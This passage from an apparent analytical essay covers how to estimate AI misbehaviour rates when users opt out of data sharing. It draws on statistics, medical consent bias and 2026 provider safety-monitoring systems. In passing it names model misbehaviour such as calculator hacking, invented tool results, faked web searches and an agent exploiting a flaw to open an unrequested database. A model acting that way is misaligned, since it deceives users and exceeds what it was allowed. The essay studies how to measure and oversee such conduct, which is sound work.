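| Anthropic, Claude Code sample | Free, Pro and Max users who had opted in | Team, Enterprise, API, other consumers |
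| *How People Use ChatGPT* | One message per sampled conversation on consumer plans | Business plans |
| *How Organizations Use AI* | Enterprise messages from 973 organisations | Personal accounts, API, other subscription plans |
| *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* | Exported histories of paid volunteers in four countries | Everyone who did not volunteer |

These populations all differ, so their rates are not directly comparable. The Enterprise study also weakens the idea that permission alone determines which traffic a rate can cover. OpenAI excludes Enterprise traffic from its misbehaviour rates, but it ran automated classifiers over millions of Enterprise messages for economic research. It reported only aggregates, and no researcher reviewed individual messages. OpenAI's agreements with customers may allow this for economic research but not for measuring misbehaviour, though a grader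 that detects invented tool results could technically run in much the same way.

### How a narrow figure becomes a general one

This position depends on readers remembering the restriction, and even the people who publish the figures do not always do so. OpenAI's public account of the work by Williams and colleagues mentions the consent rule but not the exclusion of temporary chats and attachments. A comparison table describes the method as representative of risks above a certain prevalence "in current deployment traffic". Someone who reads only the public account would reasonably think the rates cover more than they do.

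The abstract of *How People Use ChatGPT* mentions the consumer product but describes the data as a "representative sample of ChatGPT conversations". It puts messages unrelated to work at more than 70% "of all usage". That figure covers only consumer plans, and the missing Enterprise messages are presumably mostly about work. If they made up 10% of all messages and every one concerned work, a 70% share would fall to 63%. The published figure is correct for consumer plans but too high for ChatGPT as a whole, which a reader of the abstract could easily miss.

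Readers can easily interpret a misbehaviour rate the same way, since "206.8 per 100,000 responses" doesn't specify whose responses were counted. Developers could reduce the problem by naming the population in the rate, as in "per 100,000 eligible consumer ChatGPT responses", but journalists and policymakers would probably still shorten it.

### When the group changes over time

A narrower estimand also has to stay the same from one measurement to the next. Suppose a developer's sample contains casual chats, with 20 incidents per 100,000 responses, and long work tasks, with 80. If casual chats supply three quarters of the responses, the measured rate is 35. The developer then opts small-business accounts out by default, which removes half of the long-task responses. The rate falls to about 28.6, although the model and its users have behaved as before. With 700,000 graded responses, that drop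 is too large to attribute to chance, so it would look like a real improvement.

Each figure is correct for the users who were eligible at the time, but the difference between them does not show whether the model changed. ICH warns that changing an estimand during a trial can damage the trial's credibility, and expects researchers to record the change formally. The problem is harder for developers because their population can change without any action on their part, for example when a news story prompts people to check their privacy settings. A new model can also attract new users. Anthropic timed the Claude Code sample to span a model release so that METR could compare use before and after, but such a comparison can reflect changes in who used the tool as well as in how the model behaved.

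The whole deployment can change while the sampled group stays the same. Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues found that the number of tokens (word fragments) ChatGPT Enterprise customers received from the models grew about sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Unless the sampled consumer traffic grew as fast, a rate that excludes Enterprise covered a smaller share of OpenAI's model activity by the end of that period.

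Developers can guard against some of this. When a rule changes, they can calculate the rate under both the old and the new rule for the same weeks, which shows how much of the change in the rate comes from the rule. They can also hold the mix of traffic constant. OpenAI does something similar in its usage statistics because changes in its logging system had made some days count for too much. It weights messages so that each day has its true share of the month's traffic, with no weight above 1.5. This works because OpenAI knows how many messages people sent each day, including those it did not sample. A developer could do the same with counts by plan or country, but those counts would not show a change in the kind of people who consent within a plan.

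## The case that the missing part can be corrected or bounded

A developer that wants the misbehavior rate for its whole deployment can treat opted-out traffic as missing data. Some statistical methods then give a single corrected rate, while others give only a range. A more precise answer generally requires stronger assumptions about the traffic the developer cannot observe.

Clinical researchers face the same trade-off when patients drop out. They can include every patient by filling in missing outcomes, but *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting randomised trials, warns that this is guaranteed to avoid bias only under strong assumptions. *Strategies for handling missing data in randomised trials* (White, 2011) recommends justifying those assumptions from knowledge of the subject and checking how much the result changes without them.

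### Weighting the observed traffic

Developers usually know something about opted-out traffic, such as how many responses they served on each plan and in each country. Inverse-probability weighting uses these records. For example, if a developer can observe only half of the responses on one plan, it counts each observed response from that plan twice.

With G again 1 for a response that misbehaved and 0 for any other, let e be the probability of observing a response with the same recorded characteristics, and N the number of all responses served. The estimate is

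overall rate = 100,000 × (sum of G/e over observed responses) / N

Suppose free users opt out less often than paid users, and the developer grades everything it may observe:

| | Free users | Paid users | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses served | 600,000 | 300,000 | 900,000 |
| Share observed (e) | 90% | 60% | 80% |
| Incidents observed | 108 | 144 | 252 |
| Observed rate per 100,000 | 20 | 80 | 35 |
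| Incidents after weighting | 120 | 240 | 360 |
| Weighted rate per 100,000 | 20 | 80 | 40 |

The unweighted rate of 35 is too low because paid users opt out more often and encounter the behaviour more often. Weighting the sample to restore their share of the traffic raises the rate to 40.

That figure is correct only if opted-out users encounter the behaviour as often as consenting users on the same plan. Statisticians call this assumption missing at random, which means that once the analyst accounts for recorded characteristics, whether an outcome is missing does not depend on the outcome. If opted-out paid users encountered the behaviour twice as often as consenting paid users, the true rate would be about 51, but weighting would still give 40. Adding characteristics such as language or conversation length to the weighting can make the assumption more believable.

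The developer also needs a record of which traffic was opted out and what kind it was. Papadogeorgou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Addressing selection bias in cluster randomized experiments via weighting*, studied trials in which researchers have no data on people who did not join. They proved that weighting can recover a treatment's effect among those who joined if recorded characteristics explain who joins, but that it generally cannot recover the effect in the whole population. Their result concerns comparisons of treatments, but a developer estimating a single rate has a similar problem if it does not know the make-up of its opted-out traffic.

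Finally, every kind of traffic needs some chance of being observed. OpenAI's misbehaviour sample contains no Enterprise or API conversations, so e is zero for them and weighting cannot account for them. The developer would have to assume that these conversations resemble some kind of consumer traffic. Very small values of e are also a problem. If the developer observes 1% of some group's responses, each response the grader flags there counts as 100, including those it flags by mistake.

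### Modelling the decision to refuse

HIV surveys show how the missing-at-random assumption can fail. People who know or suspect that they are HIV positive are more likely to decline a test, according to research cited in *Adjusting HIV prevalence estimates for non-participation*. McGovern, Canning and Bärnighausen (2018), in *Accounting for non-response bias using participation incentives and survey design*, analysed a 2010 survey in rural South Africa in which 45% of women and 33% of men agreed to be tested. They compared several ways of estimating prevalence in the whole population, including selection models, which allow for unrecorded differences between people who refuse a test and people who accept one.

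The economist James Heckman introduced the selection model in the 1970s. An analyst writes one equation for whether a person takes part and another for the outcome, and allows the unexplained parts of the two to be correlated. To estimate that correlation credibly, the analyst needs a selection variable, which affects whether people take part but is otherwise unrelated to the outcome.

In the South African survey, interviewers offered some households a food voucher worth 50 rand. An earlier evaluation found that the voucher raised participation by 25 percentage points. HIV was more common among people tested after receiving a voucher than among those tested without one. If the two groups were otherwise alike, the people the voucher persuaded must have been HIV positive more often than those who would have agreed anyway. The model extends that pattern to people who refused even with a voucher.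 The survey team had not assigned vouchers at random, so McGovern and colleagues also used the identity of the interviewer, which affects whether people agree to be tested.

| Method | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| People who agreed to be tested | 27% | 16% |
| Refusers' status filled in from recorded characteristics | 28% | 17% |
| Selection model, vouchers and interviewers | 37% | 21% |
| Selection model, vouchers only | 39% | 33% |
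| No assumption about refusers | 12–68% | 5–73% |

Filling in refusers' HIV status from their age, education, household possessions and other recorded characteristics barely changed the estimates. The selection models changed them much more, by an amount that depended on the model. For men, the estimate based on vouchers alone has a 95% interval from 19% to 46%. The results also depend on the mathematical form assumed for the link between refusing and being HIV positive. With the standard form, the voucher estimate for women is 33% instead of 39%.

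McGovern and colleagues note that with a yes-or-no outcome, analysts cannot estimate the overall rate without assuming a form of this kind. Misbehaviour is also a yes-or-no outcome, and it is far rarer than HIV was in this population, so a selection model would have much less information to estimate from. The model might still show that users who refuse differ from those who consent, but a precise corrected rate from it would deserve little trust.

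### Varying the relative rate

The developer can also leave k, the relative rate in opted-out traffic, undecided and report the overall rate for a range of values. This is a sensitivity analysis. It becomes most useful when the developer also reports the value of k at which a decision would change. Rearranging the earlier formula for the overall rate gives

critical k = (threshold / observed rate − p) / (1 − p)

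Suppose a developer has promised to fix calculator hacking before its next release if the overall rate exceeds 50 per 100,000. If the observed rate is 35 per 100,000 and p is 0.8, the critical k is about 3.1. The developer can say that its decision not to delay the release holds unless opted-out users encounter the behaviour more than 3.1 times as often as consenting users. At 39 per 100,000, the top of the sampling interval for 700,000 graded responses, the critical k falls to 2.4.

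Weighting and sensitivity analysis also work together. In the example of free and paid users, the difference in plans alone makes k about 1.7, so the overall rate reaches 50 if opted-out users encounter the behaviour only 1.8 times as often as consenting users on the same plan. A reader who thought 3.1 was implausible might find 1.8 plausible.

*Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (Stoye, 2020) deals with a close parallel from the early months of COVID-19, when few people had been tested. It puts limits on κ, the odds of being tested for infected people divided by the odds for uninfected people. If we replace infection with misbehaviour and testing with observation, κ is almost exactly 1/k when misbehaviour is rare.

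Stoye assumed that infected people were at least as likely to be tested as uninfected people, and that tests caught between 70% and 95% of infections. Those two assumptions were enough to put Italy's infection fatality rate well above that of influenza by mid-April 2020. A developer could similarly assume that opted-out users encounter misbehaviour no more often than others, which would cap the overall rate at 35. But there is little reason to be confident of that. Stoye notes that infected people might be less likely to be tested if testing carried a stigma, and chatbot users might similarly opt out to hide an embarrassing subject.

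Smith and VanderWeele offer a way to judge whether a given k is plausible. They designed their selection bounds for a ratio of risks between two groups, and an appendix extends them to differences in risk. One of their examples is a study of Zika virus in Brazil, which found that the odds of microcephaly, an abnormally small head, were 73 times as high with infection. The study missed pregnancies that ended in miscarriage or abortion. The bound is the product of two terms, one for infected women and one for uninfected women, each of the form

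(a × b) / (a + b − 1)

Here a is the largest factor by which a hidden trait can multiply the risk of the outcome, and b is the largest factor by which the trait's frequency can differ between the women included in the study and those left out. Smith and VanderWeele suppose that the trait is access to medical care, that a is 2 in both groups of women, and that b is 1.7 in one group and 1.5 in the other. The bias is then at most a factor of 1.51, so the odds are still at least 48 times as high.

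One of the bound's two terms is enough to limit k if a hidden trait accounts for the whole difference between opted-out and consenting traffic. The full bound does not apply to a single misbehaviour rate, because there is no second group. If a behaviour is three times as common in health conversations, and such conversations are twice as common among opted-out users, k can be at most 1.5. For k to reach 3.1, either a or b would have to be at least 5.7. For k to reach 1.8 among users on the same plan, either a or b would have to be at least 3.1.

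### Assuming nothing about the missing traffic

The economist Charles Manski worked out what analysts can conclude from incomplete data without assuming anything about the missing part. The lowest possible misbehaviour rate is the one in which no unobserved response misbehaves, and the highest is the one in which they all do:

p × observed rate ≤ overall rate ≤ p × observed rate + (1 − p) × 100,000

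With an observed rate of 35 per 100,000 and p at 0.8, the overall rate lies between 28 and 20,028 per 100,000. The upper limit is useless because the rate would reach it only if the model misbehaved in every response to opted-out users. The width of the range depends only on how much traffic is missing, so the method works especially badly for rare events. Even a developer that observed 99.9% of its traffic would get a range 100 per 100,000 wide, almost three times the observed rate.

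The lower limit is more useful. Sampling and grader error aside, a regulator could be sure that the model misbehaves at least 28 times per 100,000 responses across the whole deployment, however it behaves with opted-out users.

*Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate* (Manski and Molinari, 2020) applied such bounds to Illinois, New York and Italy, where fewer than 2% of people had been tested by early April 2020. Without assumptions about untested people, the bounds on the infection rate were more than 98 percentage points apart. Assuming that untested people were infected no more often than tested people lowered the upper bounds in the three places to between 51% and 65%.

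Stoye objected to another of their assumptions, that between 10% and 40% of people who tested negative were actually infected. That assumption kept the upper limit from ever falling below 40%, even if every test came back negative. A wide range can look more cautious than it is, so a developer that reports a range should explain which assumptions produced each end.

### Collecting new information

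Developers can also change how they collect data to learn something about users who would normally refuse. For example, they can randomise how they ask for consent, which supplies the selection variable that Heckman's method requires. Medical researchers have used a related design, randomly assigning people to opt-in or opt-out consent.

*Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025) uses a survey that invited 131,672 academics and randomly offered them no incentive, a gift-card lottery, a vote on which charities would receive a donation, or both the lottery and the vote. Only 3.3% completed it. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) randomised incentives and reminders, and had a response rate of 1.9% with neither and about 4.5% with both incentives and two reminders. These designs can show whether people who need more persuading differ from other respondents, but more than 95% of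 those invited did not respond. A developer that already observes most of its traffic would have to extrapolate to a much smaller share.

Suppose a chatbot developer randomly shows each user one of two versions of a consent request. With the first version, it can observe 80% of responses and finds 35 incidents per 100,000 observed responses. With the second, it can observe 90% and finds 38. Per 100,000 responses served, whether observed or not, it finds 28 incidents in the first group and 34.2 in the second. If the second version only adds people who would have refused the first, the extra 10% of traffic accounts for the 6.2 additional incidents, a rate of 62 per 100,000. If the remaining 10% of traffic had the same rate, the overall rate would be about 40 per 100,000.

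This works only if the request changes who consents without changing how people use the chatbot. A message reminding users that staff might read their chats could make them more guarded, and then the two groups wouldn't be comparable. The estimate is also imprecise when incidents are rare. With 700,000 graded responses in each group, the 95% interval around 62 runs from about 8 to 116.

Researchers can get some of the same information from repeated requests. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) corrects for non-response by using differences in who responds as requests accumulate. The method needs data only from people who eventually respond.

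The developer could also pick a small random sample of opted-out users and ask permission, perhaps in return for payment, to grade some of the model's future responses to them. If it graded 20,000 such responses and the true rate among them was 105 per 100,000, it would expect to find about 21 incidents. Combined with the observed rate of 35, that would put the overall rate at about 49, with a 95% interval of roughly 40 to 58. This is much narrower than the range of 28 to 20,028, and it would take less than 3% of the grading that went into the GPT-5.4 sample.

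But the calculation assumes that everyone in the follow-up sample agrees. If half of them refuse again, the developer still knows nothing about half of the missing traffic. Liao and colleagues accept that an analyst buying data often cannot get everyone to take part, so removing all bias may be unrealistic. They therefore designed payments to minimise a weighted combination of bias and variance.

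### Asking for one noised value

Some people who refuse to share their conversations might be willing to share one deliberately unreliable fact about them. Chen and colleagues built a method called DiPPS (Differentially Private Propensity Scores) on this idea. It has five steps:

1. The analyst uses data from people who share it to train a model that sorts records into clusters. For a chatbot, these might be topics of conversation.
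2. The analyst sends the model to people who do not share their data, and each person's device calculates how strongly that person's data belongs to each cluster.
3. The device picks one cluster at random, favouring those that fit the data better, and returns only that choice.
4. The analyst corrects the totals for the added randomness and estimates how common each cluster is among people who do not share.
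5. The analyst calculates the probability that data from each cluster is shared, and weights the shared data by the inverse of that probability.

The random choice provides local differential privacy, a guarantee that no answer is more than e^ε times as likely from one person's data as from anyone else's. A smaller ε gives more privacy, and a typical value is 1. With ten clusters and ε = 1, someone whose data belongs entirely to one cluster returns that cluster about 15% of the time, compared with 10% for a random guess. A single answer therefore reveals little, but the analyst can estimate the totals if enough people answer.

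Chen and colleagues tested DiPPS on data about web visits, credit cards, access to food and the weather around Beijing. They had everyone's data and simulated refusal by splitting each dataset on one variable. In the credit-card data, for example, they treated customers who had defaulted as refusers. They then measured the distance between the estimated and true distributions of the refusers' data. Compared with using the participants' data alone, DiPPS reduced this distance in every test, by 4% to 35% at ε = 1. The largest reduction was in the food data, where the same method without privacy noise achieved 92%. Some individual statistics became worse, including the credit-card medians. Chen and colleagues describe the improvement as often only moderate.

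DiPPS corrects for differences in how common each cluster is. Its weights can account for opted-out users discussing health more often, but not for a model misbehaving more in their health conversations than in other people's. The method also leaves out people who refuse to share even a noised value. With chatbots, the provider usually processes conversations on its own servers, so users would have to trust it to do the clustering and add the noise as promised, unless their own devices did both.

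The developer could avoid using clusters by asking each opted-out user for a noised answer about misbehaviour itself, but the noise would make rare events very hard to measure. Suppose each user's device gives the true answer to a yes-or-no question 73% of the time and the opposite answer otherwise, which corresponds to ε = 1. To estimate a rate of 105 per 100,000 to within about 40, the developer would need answers from about 23 million users.

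### When nobody knows why people opted out

A user's reason for opting out may predict the model's misbehaviour better than anything the developer records. An account log might show that someone turned off data sharing in March, but not that they did so before asking about a divorce or a drug problem. Weighting by plan and country would treat that person like someone who objects to AI training on principle. The HIV survey suggests that the resulting error can be large. Adjusting for recorded characteristics moved the estimate for women by one percentage point, while the model that allowed for unrecorded differences moved it by ten, although nobody knows the true figure.

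A developer could ask people why they are changing the setting, but many might decline to answer. An employer may also have made the choice for its employees, and the developer would learn little from the employer's reasons about what each employee asks.

This objection is strong against a single corrected rate but much weaker against a range. Presenting 35 as the overall rate means assuming, without evidence, that k is 1. If the developer instead reports an overall rate of 31.5 to 49 for k between 0.5 and 3, readers can see the assumption and argue with it. Manski and Molinari make the same case about infection rates, calling it "misguided" to report point estimates based on poorly justified assumptions.

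The developer still has to justify its range for k. A developer that wanted to look precise could let k vary only from 0.9 to 1.1 and report an overall rate between 34.3 and 35.7. Publishing the critical k alongside the range would let outsiders compare it with their own view of opted-out users. A follow-up sample or a randomised consent request would give both sides better evidence for choosing k.

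## The case for measuring all traffic, including that of users who refuse

If a developer graded a random sample of all its traffic, including that of opted-out users, it would not need to guess the relative rate k. The observed share p would be 1, so there would be no bias from leaving people out, whatever k was. The developer could also measure k by comparing opted-out users with the rest. Counting everyone is the part of intention-to-treat analysis that applies to a single rate.

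A developer can measure all traffic by grading a small sample of it, as long as every response has a known chance of selection. A developer that served a billion responses and graded 700,000 would grade about one in 1,400. If the grader returned only a count, no employee would have to see a conversation. The developer would still be measuring people who were opted out, whether by their own choice, their employer's choice or a default setting.

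### Counting people without asking them

Public health agencies count cases of many diseases without asking each patient. Under the World Health Organization's 2017 guidelines on the ethics of public health surveillance, individuals are obliged to contribute when agencies need reliable and complete data and have suitable protections in place. The agencies then have no ethical duty to obtain informed consent. Under the same guidelines, agencies should not share identifiable data with bodies likely to use it against the people it describes.

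Some medical researchers make a similar case for studying existing patient records without consent. *Let's get the best quality research we can* (Hill, Turner and colleagues, 2013) describes their main arguments: the research does not affect the patient's care, clinicians already audit records without asking, and asking changes who is in the study. All three apply fairly well to AI. Grading a finished response does not alter it, providers already run automated safety checks on opted-out conversations, and a sample limited to consenting users may be biased.

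However, few of the people missing from studies of medical records actively refused, according to research that Hill and colleagues cite. Many never replied or had a doctor who denied access. A chatbot user who switches off data sharing has actively refused. An office worker whose account is opted out by default is more like the patient who never replied. But that worker's employer may owe confidentiality to clients or patients who never agreed to share their data.

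Hill and colleagues also held focus groups with 19 British men in their fifties and sixties. They had invited about 320, so those who came were probably unusually well disposed to research. All of them would have let researchers review their records if asked, but they were evenly split on whether researchers could do so without asking. The reluctant ones became more accepting after a presentation on selection bias. Some still worried about commercial gain, and in many of the 27 papers the researchers reviewed, people objected more strongly to data being sold for profit. People might therefore be less willing to accept such measurement from an AI developer studying its own product than from the National Health Service.

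The strength of the privacy objection depends partly on what the user refused. OpenAI's setting lets users refuse to have their conversations used to improve its models. Developers measure misbehaviour largely to reduce it, which seems to count as model improvement. But a developer could also classify the measurement as safety monitoring, which users cannot switch off. Both readings are plausible, so a developer that adopted the second without telling anyone would make the setting misleading. The developer could instead state next to the setting that it counts misbehaviour in all conversations. That would be more honest, but users who objected would have to stop using the product to avoid being counted.

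The WHO's rule against using the data to act against people suggests that the developer could also keep the misbehaviour count separate from the systems that suspend accounts. The count does not require users' names. The monitoring systems that AI companies built for business customers in 2026 do not make this separation, because they were mostly meant to catch abuse.

### The retention dispute of 2026

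Until 2026, business customers with zero data retention could use the leading models while the provider checked each request separately and then discarded the text. Anthropic changed this in June with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. *Covered Models* requires prompts and responses on these models and their successors to be kept for at least 30 days. Anthropic's reason was that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. In a briefing reported in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in another.

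OpenAI agreed about the problem but proposed a different remedy. On 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across requests without letting OpenAI staff see the text. The preview contained few technical details, and The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that outsiders could not check the central claim until OpenAI published a promised white paper.

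In September Anthropic announced an alternative to holding the data itself. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system developed with more than 100 companies, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important. Many of these customers accepted the security argument for retention but could not easily use models that required it, because strict rules govern who may read material such as lawyers' privileged documents and drug-safety reports. Until the system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications.

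OpenAI began a phased rollout of its system to API customers on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a buyers' guide from the consultancy Convective. The white paper is also out, and OpenAI refers customers to it in its documentation. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Anthropic's system entered public beta in November.

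The two companies' policies are now closer than they looked in August. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from particular customers for particular models, after giving written notice. It may then keep their content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, which people may not review unless the law requires it. If it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may instead keep content that its classifiers flag and have staff read it.

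### Where the text goes

Under Private Safety Processing with zero data retention, the model first answers the request. If a safety classifier refers the exchange for further checks, or a sampling policy selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage, where they expire after 30 days. Convective adds that OpenAI keeps an index of where each record is, but no copy. Automated systems can then examine related exchanges together. When they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI sees only its category and severity.

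Enterprise Frontier Safeguards also keeps the text in the customer's cloud account. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic, and when they detect a possible threat they create a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. Pogorelec notes that a Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, so the team must look up the conversation in its own records. If a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or a service managed by Google, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and all the data stays in its environment.

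| Arrangement | Where the text sits | Who holds the keys | Who learns what |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 30-day retention | The provider's storage | The provider | The provider has the text, and automated systems review it by default |
| Private Safety Processing, customer storage | The customer's cloud account | The customer can require its own key as well as OpenAI's | The customer gets the full alert, OpenAI its category and severity |
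| Private Safety Processing, OpenAI storage (as previewed in August) | OpenAI's infrastructure | The customer | The same |
| Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's cloud account | The customer | The customer gets the flag, and Anthropic staff cannot read the text |

Even when customers hold the encryption keys, the provider's monitoring software has to decrypt their text to analyse it. Customers therefore have to trust that only this software gets access. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, a talk by the OpenAI engineer Tetali, proposes technical guarantees of this, such as remote attestation, which lets an outsider verify what software a remote machine is running. The talk also lists software updates and appeals among the open problems. The update problem would arise each time the developer improved a misbehaviour grader.

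These systems cover only part of the missing traffic. Private Safety Processing is for eligible enterprise and API customers, and Axios reports that it does not cover consumer ChatGPT plans. For opted-out consumer chats, OpenAI lacks the users' permission, and a different storage system would not provide it.

### Turning alerts into a rate

The new systems process traffic that has been missing from misbehaviour rates, but their alerts can't be used to calculate a rate. They mainly target misuse by people. Anthropic lists attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities and signs of stolen credentials. The systems also cover some misbehaviour by the model, such as an agent exploiting a software flaw to get into a database its user never asked it to open. A model that merely pretends to have searched the web would probably not trigger an alert.

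Alerts and responses are also different units. One alert may cover dozens of requests over several weeks, because the systems are designed to link them. Pogorelec cites an attack on roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent delegated tasks to others and kept stolen credentials between sessions. An analyst could count that as one case or as thousands of responses. Dividing alerts by responses would therefore give a figure that depended on how requests were grouped into alerts.

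The sampling policy in Private Safety Processing could be more useful than the alerts. Suppose a customer receives 10 million responses and classifiers refer 50,000 of them, including 1,500 in which the model misbehaved. The policy also keeps a random 1% of the remaining responses, and a grader finds 20 more incidents there. Those 20 represent about 2,000 incidents, so the estimated total is 3,500, or 35 per 100,000 responses. Counting only the referred responses would give 15 per 100,000. The 95% interval is wide, at about 26 to 44, because more than half of the estimated total is extrapolated from 20 incidents.

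This would work only if the policy selects at random and OpenAI knows the probability of selection. OpenAI would also have to run a misbehaviour grader on the records and collect the totals. Anthropic could similarly grade a random sample from its rolling window, but for some customers Amazon or Google would have to run the grader and pass on the counts. Neither company would have to move any text out of the customer's account.

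### False alarms when misbehaviour is rare

Even if a developer could grade every kind of traffic, it would still need to know how often the grader is wrong. Suppose the model misbehaves in 35 of every 100,000 responses, and the grader catches 90% of these incidents but wrongly flags 0.1% of clean responses. In 100,000 responses, the grader flags about 31 real incidents and 100 clean responses. The raw rate is then about 131 per 100,000, almost four times the true rate, and about three quarters of the flags are false.

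The correction for grader error given earlier recovers the true rate of 35 if the developer knows both error rates exactly. Small mistakes about the false-positive rate matter a great deal:

| Actual false-positive rate | Flags per 100,000 responses | Corrected rate if the developer assumes 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08% | 111 | 13 |
| 0.10% | 131 | 35 |
| 0.12% | 151 | 57 |

Graders can have false-positive rates below 0.1%. Williams and colleagues' grader for calculator hacking flagged 35.2 responses per 100,000, so its false-positive rate on that traffic cannot have been much above 0.035%. But a false-positive rate of 0.035% would produce nearly all of those flags, so the total alone does not show how many were correct.

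To measure a false-positive rate of 0.1% to within 0.01 percentage points, a developer would need trusted labels for about 380,000 clean responses. Checking flagged responses takes far fewer labels. If reviewers checked a random 400 of the flagged responses in this example and confirmed 96 as incidents, the developer could put the true rate between about 29 and 41 per 100,000 responses, provided it knew that the grader catches 90% of incidents. To check the 90% figure, it would also need labelled incidents that the grader had missed.

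Somebody would have to read those 400 responses, which the privacy rules may forbid. Anthropic says that human reviewers help by clearing false positives, but under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards those reviewers work for the customer. Customers could review a random sample of misbehaviour flags and report only how many were real. However, their reviewers might apply different standards, and customers would have little reason to do the extra work. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, customers already have to staff the queue of security alerts themselves.

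A developer could instead measure the grader's errors on consenting users' conversations and apply the same correction to everyone. This works only if the grader is equally accurate for both groups. If its false-positive rate were 0.1% for consenting users and 0.12% for opted-out users, the developer would estimate the opted-out rate at 57 and conclude that k was 1.6 when it was really 1. A grader tuned on consumer chats could easily make more errors on legal drafting or long coding tasks.

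Measuring opted-out traffic inaccurately can still be better than leaving it out. In this example, the grader's error shifts the opted-out rate by 22 per 100,000. Assuming that opted-out users have the same rate as everyone else produces a larger error when k is above about 1.6 or below about 0.4. Between those values, the assumption is more accurate than the grader. The developer needs some trusted labels from the opted-out group to know which case applies.

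### Releasing only totals

One compromise is to analyse every conversation but let people see only aggregates. Anthropic has done this since 2024 with Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. The system extracts a few attributes from each conversation, such as the topic, the language and the number of turns. It converts the topic descriptions into lists of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers, and groups them with a standard clustering algorithm. A model then writes a title and summary for each group and arranges the groups into a hierarchy that analysts can browse.

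To protect privacy, Clio's model leaves private details out of its description of each conversation and its summary of each group. The system discards groups with too few accounts or conversations, and another model removes any summary that still contains private information. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found no private information in the final groups. They offer no mathematical guarantee like differential privacy, because such guarantees are hard to apply to free-text summaries.

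In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio put 94% in the right category. That is accurate enough to support a finding such as web and mobile development making up over 10% of Claude.ai conversations, but far too inaccurate to measure an event that occurs 35 times in 100,000 responses. Clio's rule against small groups would also hide misbehaviour that affected only a few accounts. A developer measuring misbehaviour would do better to skip the clustering, have a grader answer one yes-or-no question about each response, and release only the total, because a figure such as 245 flagged responses out of 700,000 identifies nobody.

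Cost is a minor obstacle, since a Clio run on 100,000 conversations cost about $49 in 2024. Clio can also help with grader error. Anthropic has used it to find kinds of conversation that its safety classifiers flag too often or too rarely. Because this checks one model with another, it can miss mistakes that both make.

Clio is also a precedent for counting people who have not agreed to training. Tamkin and colleagues analysed a million conversations from the Free and Pro plans at a time when Anthropic did not train on users' conversations by default. Anthropic relied on a privacy policy that allowed aggregated analysis. But the study excluded business and API customers and those with zero data retention. Aggregation reduces what staff can learn about a person, but it does not resolve the objections of someone who opposes any analysis, or of an employer whose contracts forbid it.

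### Customers who leave or stay on older models

Customers who object to compulsory observation can go elsewhere. In a risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that its retention rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. Help Net Security describes regulated companies that understood the rule but could not adopt the models, because they would have had to notify their own customers and rewrite contracts. The Next Web adds that retention by the provider is hard to approve under European data protection law. It also cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that described OpenAI's preview as a bid for customers unhappy with Anthropic.

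Customers eligible for zero data retention could also avoid the rule without leaving, because Anthropic let them keep using earlier Claude models on their existing terms. The strict rule gave some customers a reason to leave or stay on older models, but this evidence doesn't show how many did.

Such choices can change the new model's rate even when the developer grades all of its traffic and the model behaves the same way throughout. Suppose regulated companies would account for 20% of a new model's responses if they all used it, and that they encounter some behaviour 105 times per 100,000 responses, while everyone else encounters it 35 times. The overall rate would then be 49. If half the regulated traffic stays on an older model, the new model's rate is about 43, and if all of it does, the rate is 35. If a more private arrangement then brings these companies back, the rate returns to 49.

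When sharing is voluntary, the developer knows how much traffic it cannot grade and can report p. When observation is mandatory, it has no such record of the customers who never adopt the model. A developer that requires observation should therefore publish the share of its traffic that comes from each type of customer alongside the misbehaviour rate. It could also compare those shares with the ones for its older models, which the missing customers may still be using.

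Keeping the text with the customer weakens this objection, because fewer customers have a reason to leave. But the developer then has more difficulty checking its grader, since the customers most likely to insist on this arrangement are those whose text no outsider may read. The more private design is therefore likely to give a more complete sample but a less certain count of the misbehaviour in it.

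## What medical studies found when they could compare consenters with refusers

A developer who has a misbehaviour rate from consenting users can rely on it, correct it or measure everyone instead. The right choice depends largely on how much outcomes differ among the people who are missing. Medical researchers can sometimes measure this difference, because hospitals and family doctors keep records on patients whether or not they agree to take part in research. The formula for misbehaviour rates also applies to these studies, with p as the share of patients who consented and k as the rate of an outcome among the rest divided by its rate among consenters. Researchers use the term consent bias for the error that results when the two groups differ in the outcome.

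### Stroke patients in Canada

The Registry of the Canadian Stroke Network was a database of patients treated for acute stroke at selected hospitals. Nurses had to ask patients for consent before enrolling them. Tu and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2004 that 39% of eligible patients enrolled in the registry's first phase and 51% in its second. Of the patients who enrolled, 6.9% died in hospital, compared with 21.7% of the patients who did not enroll.

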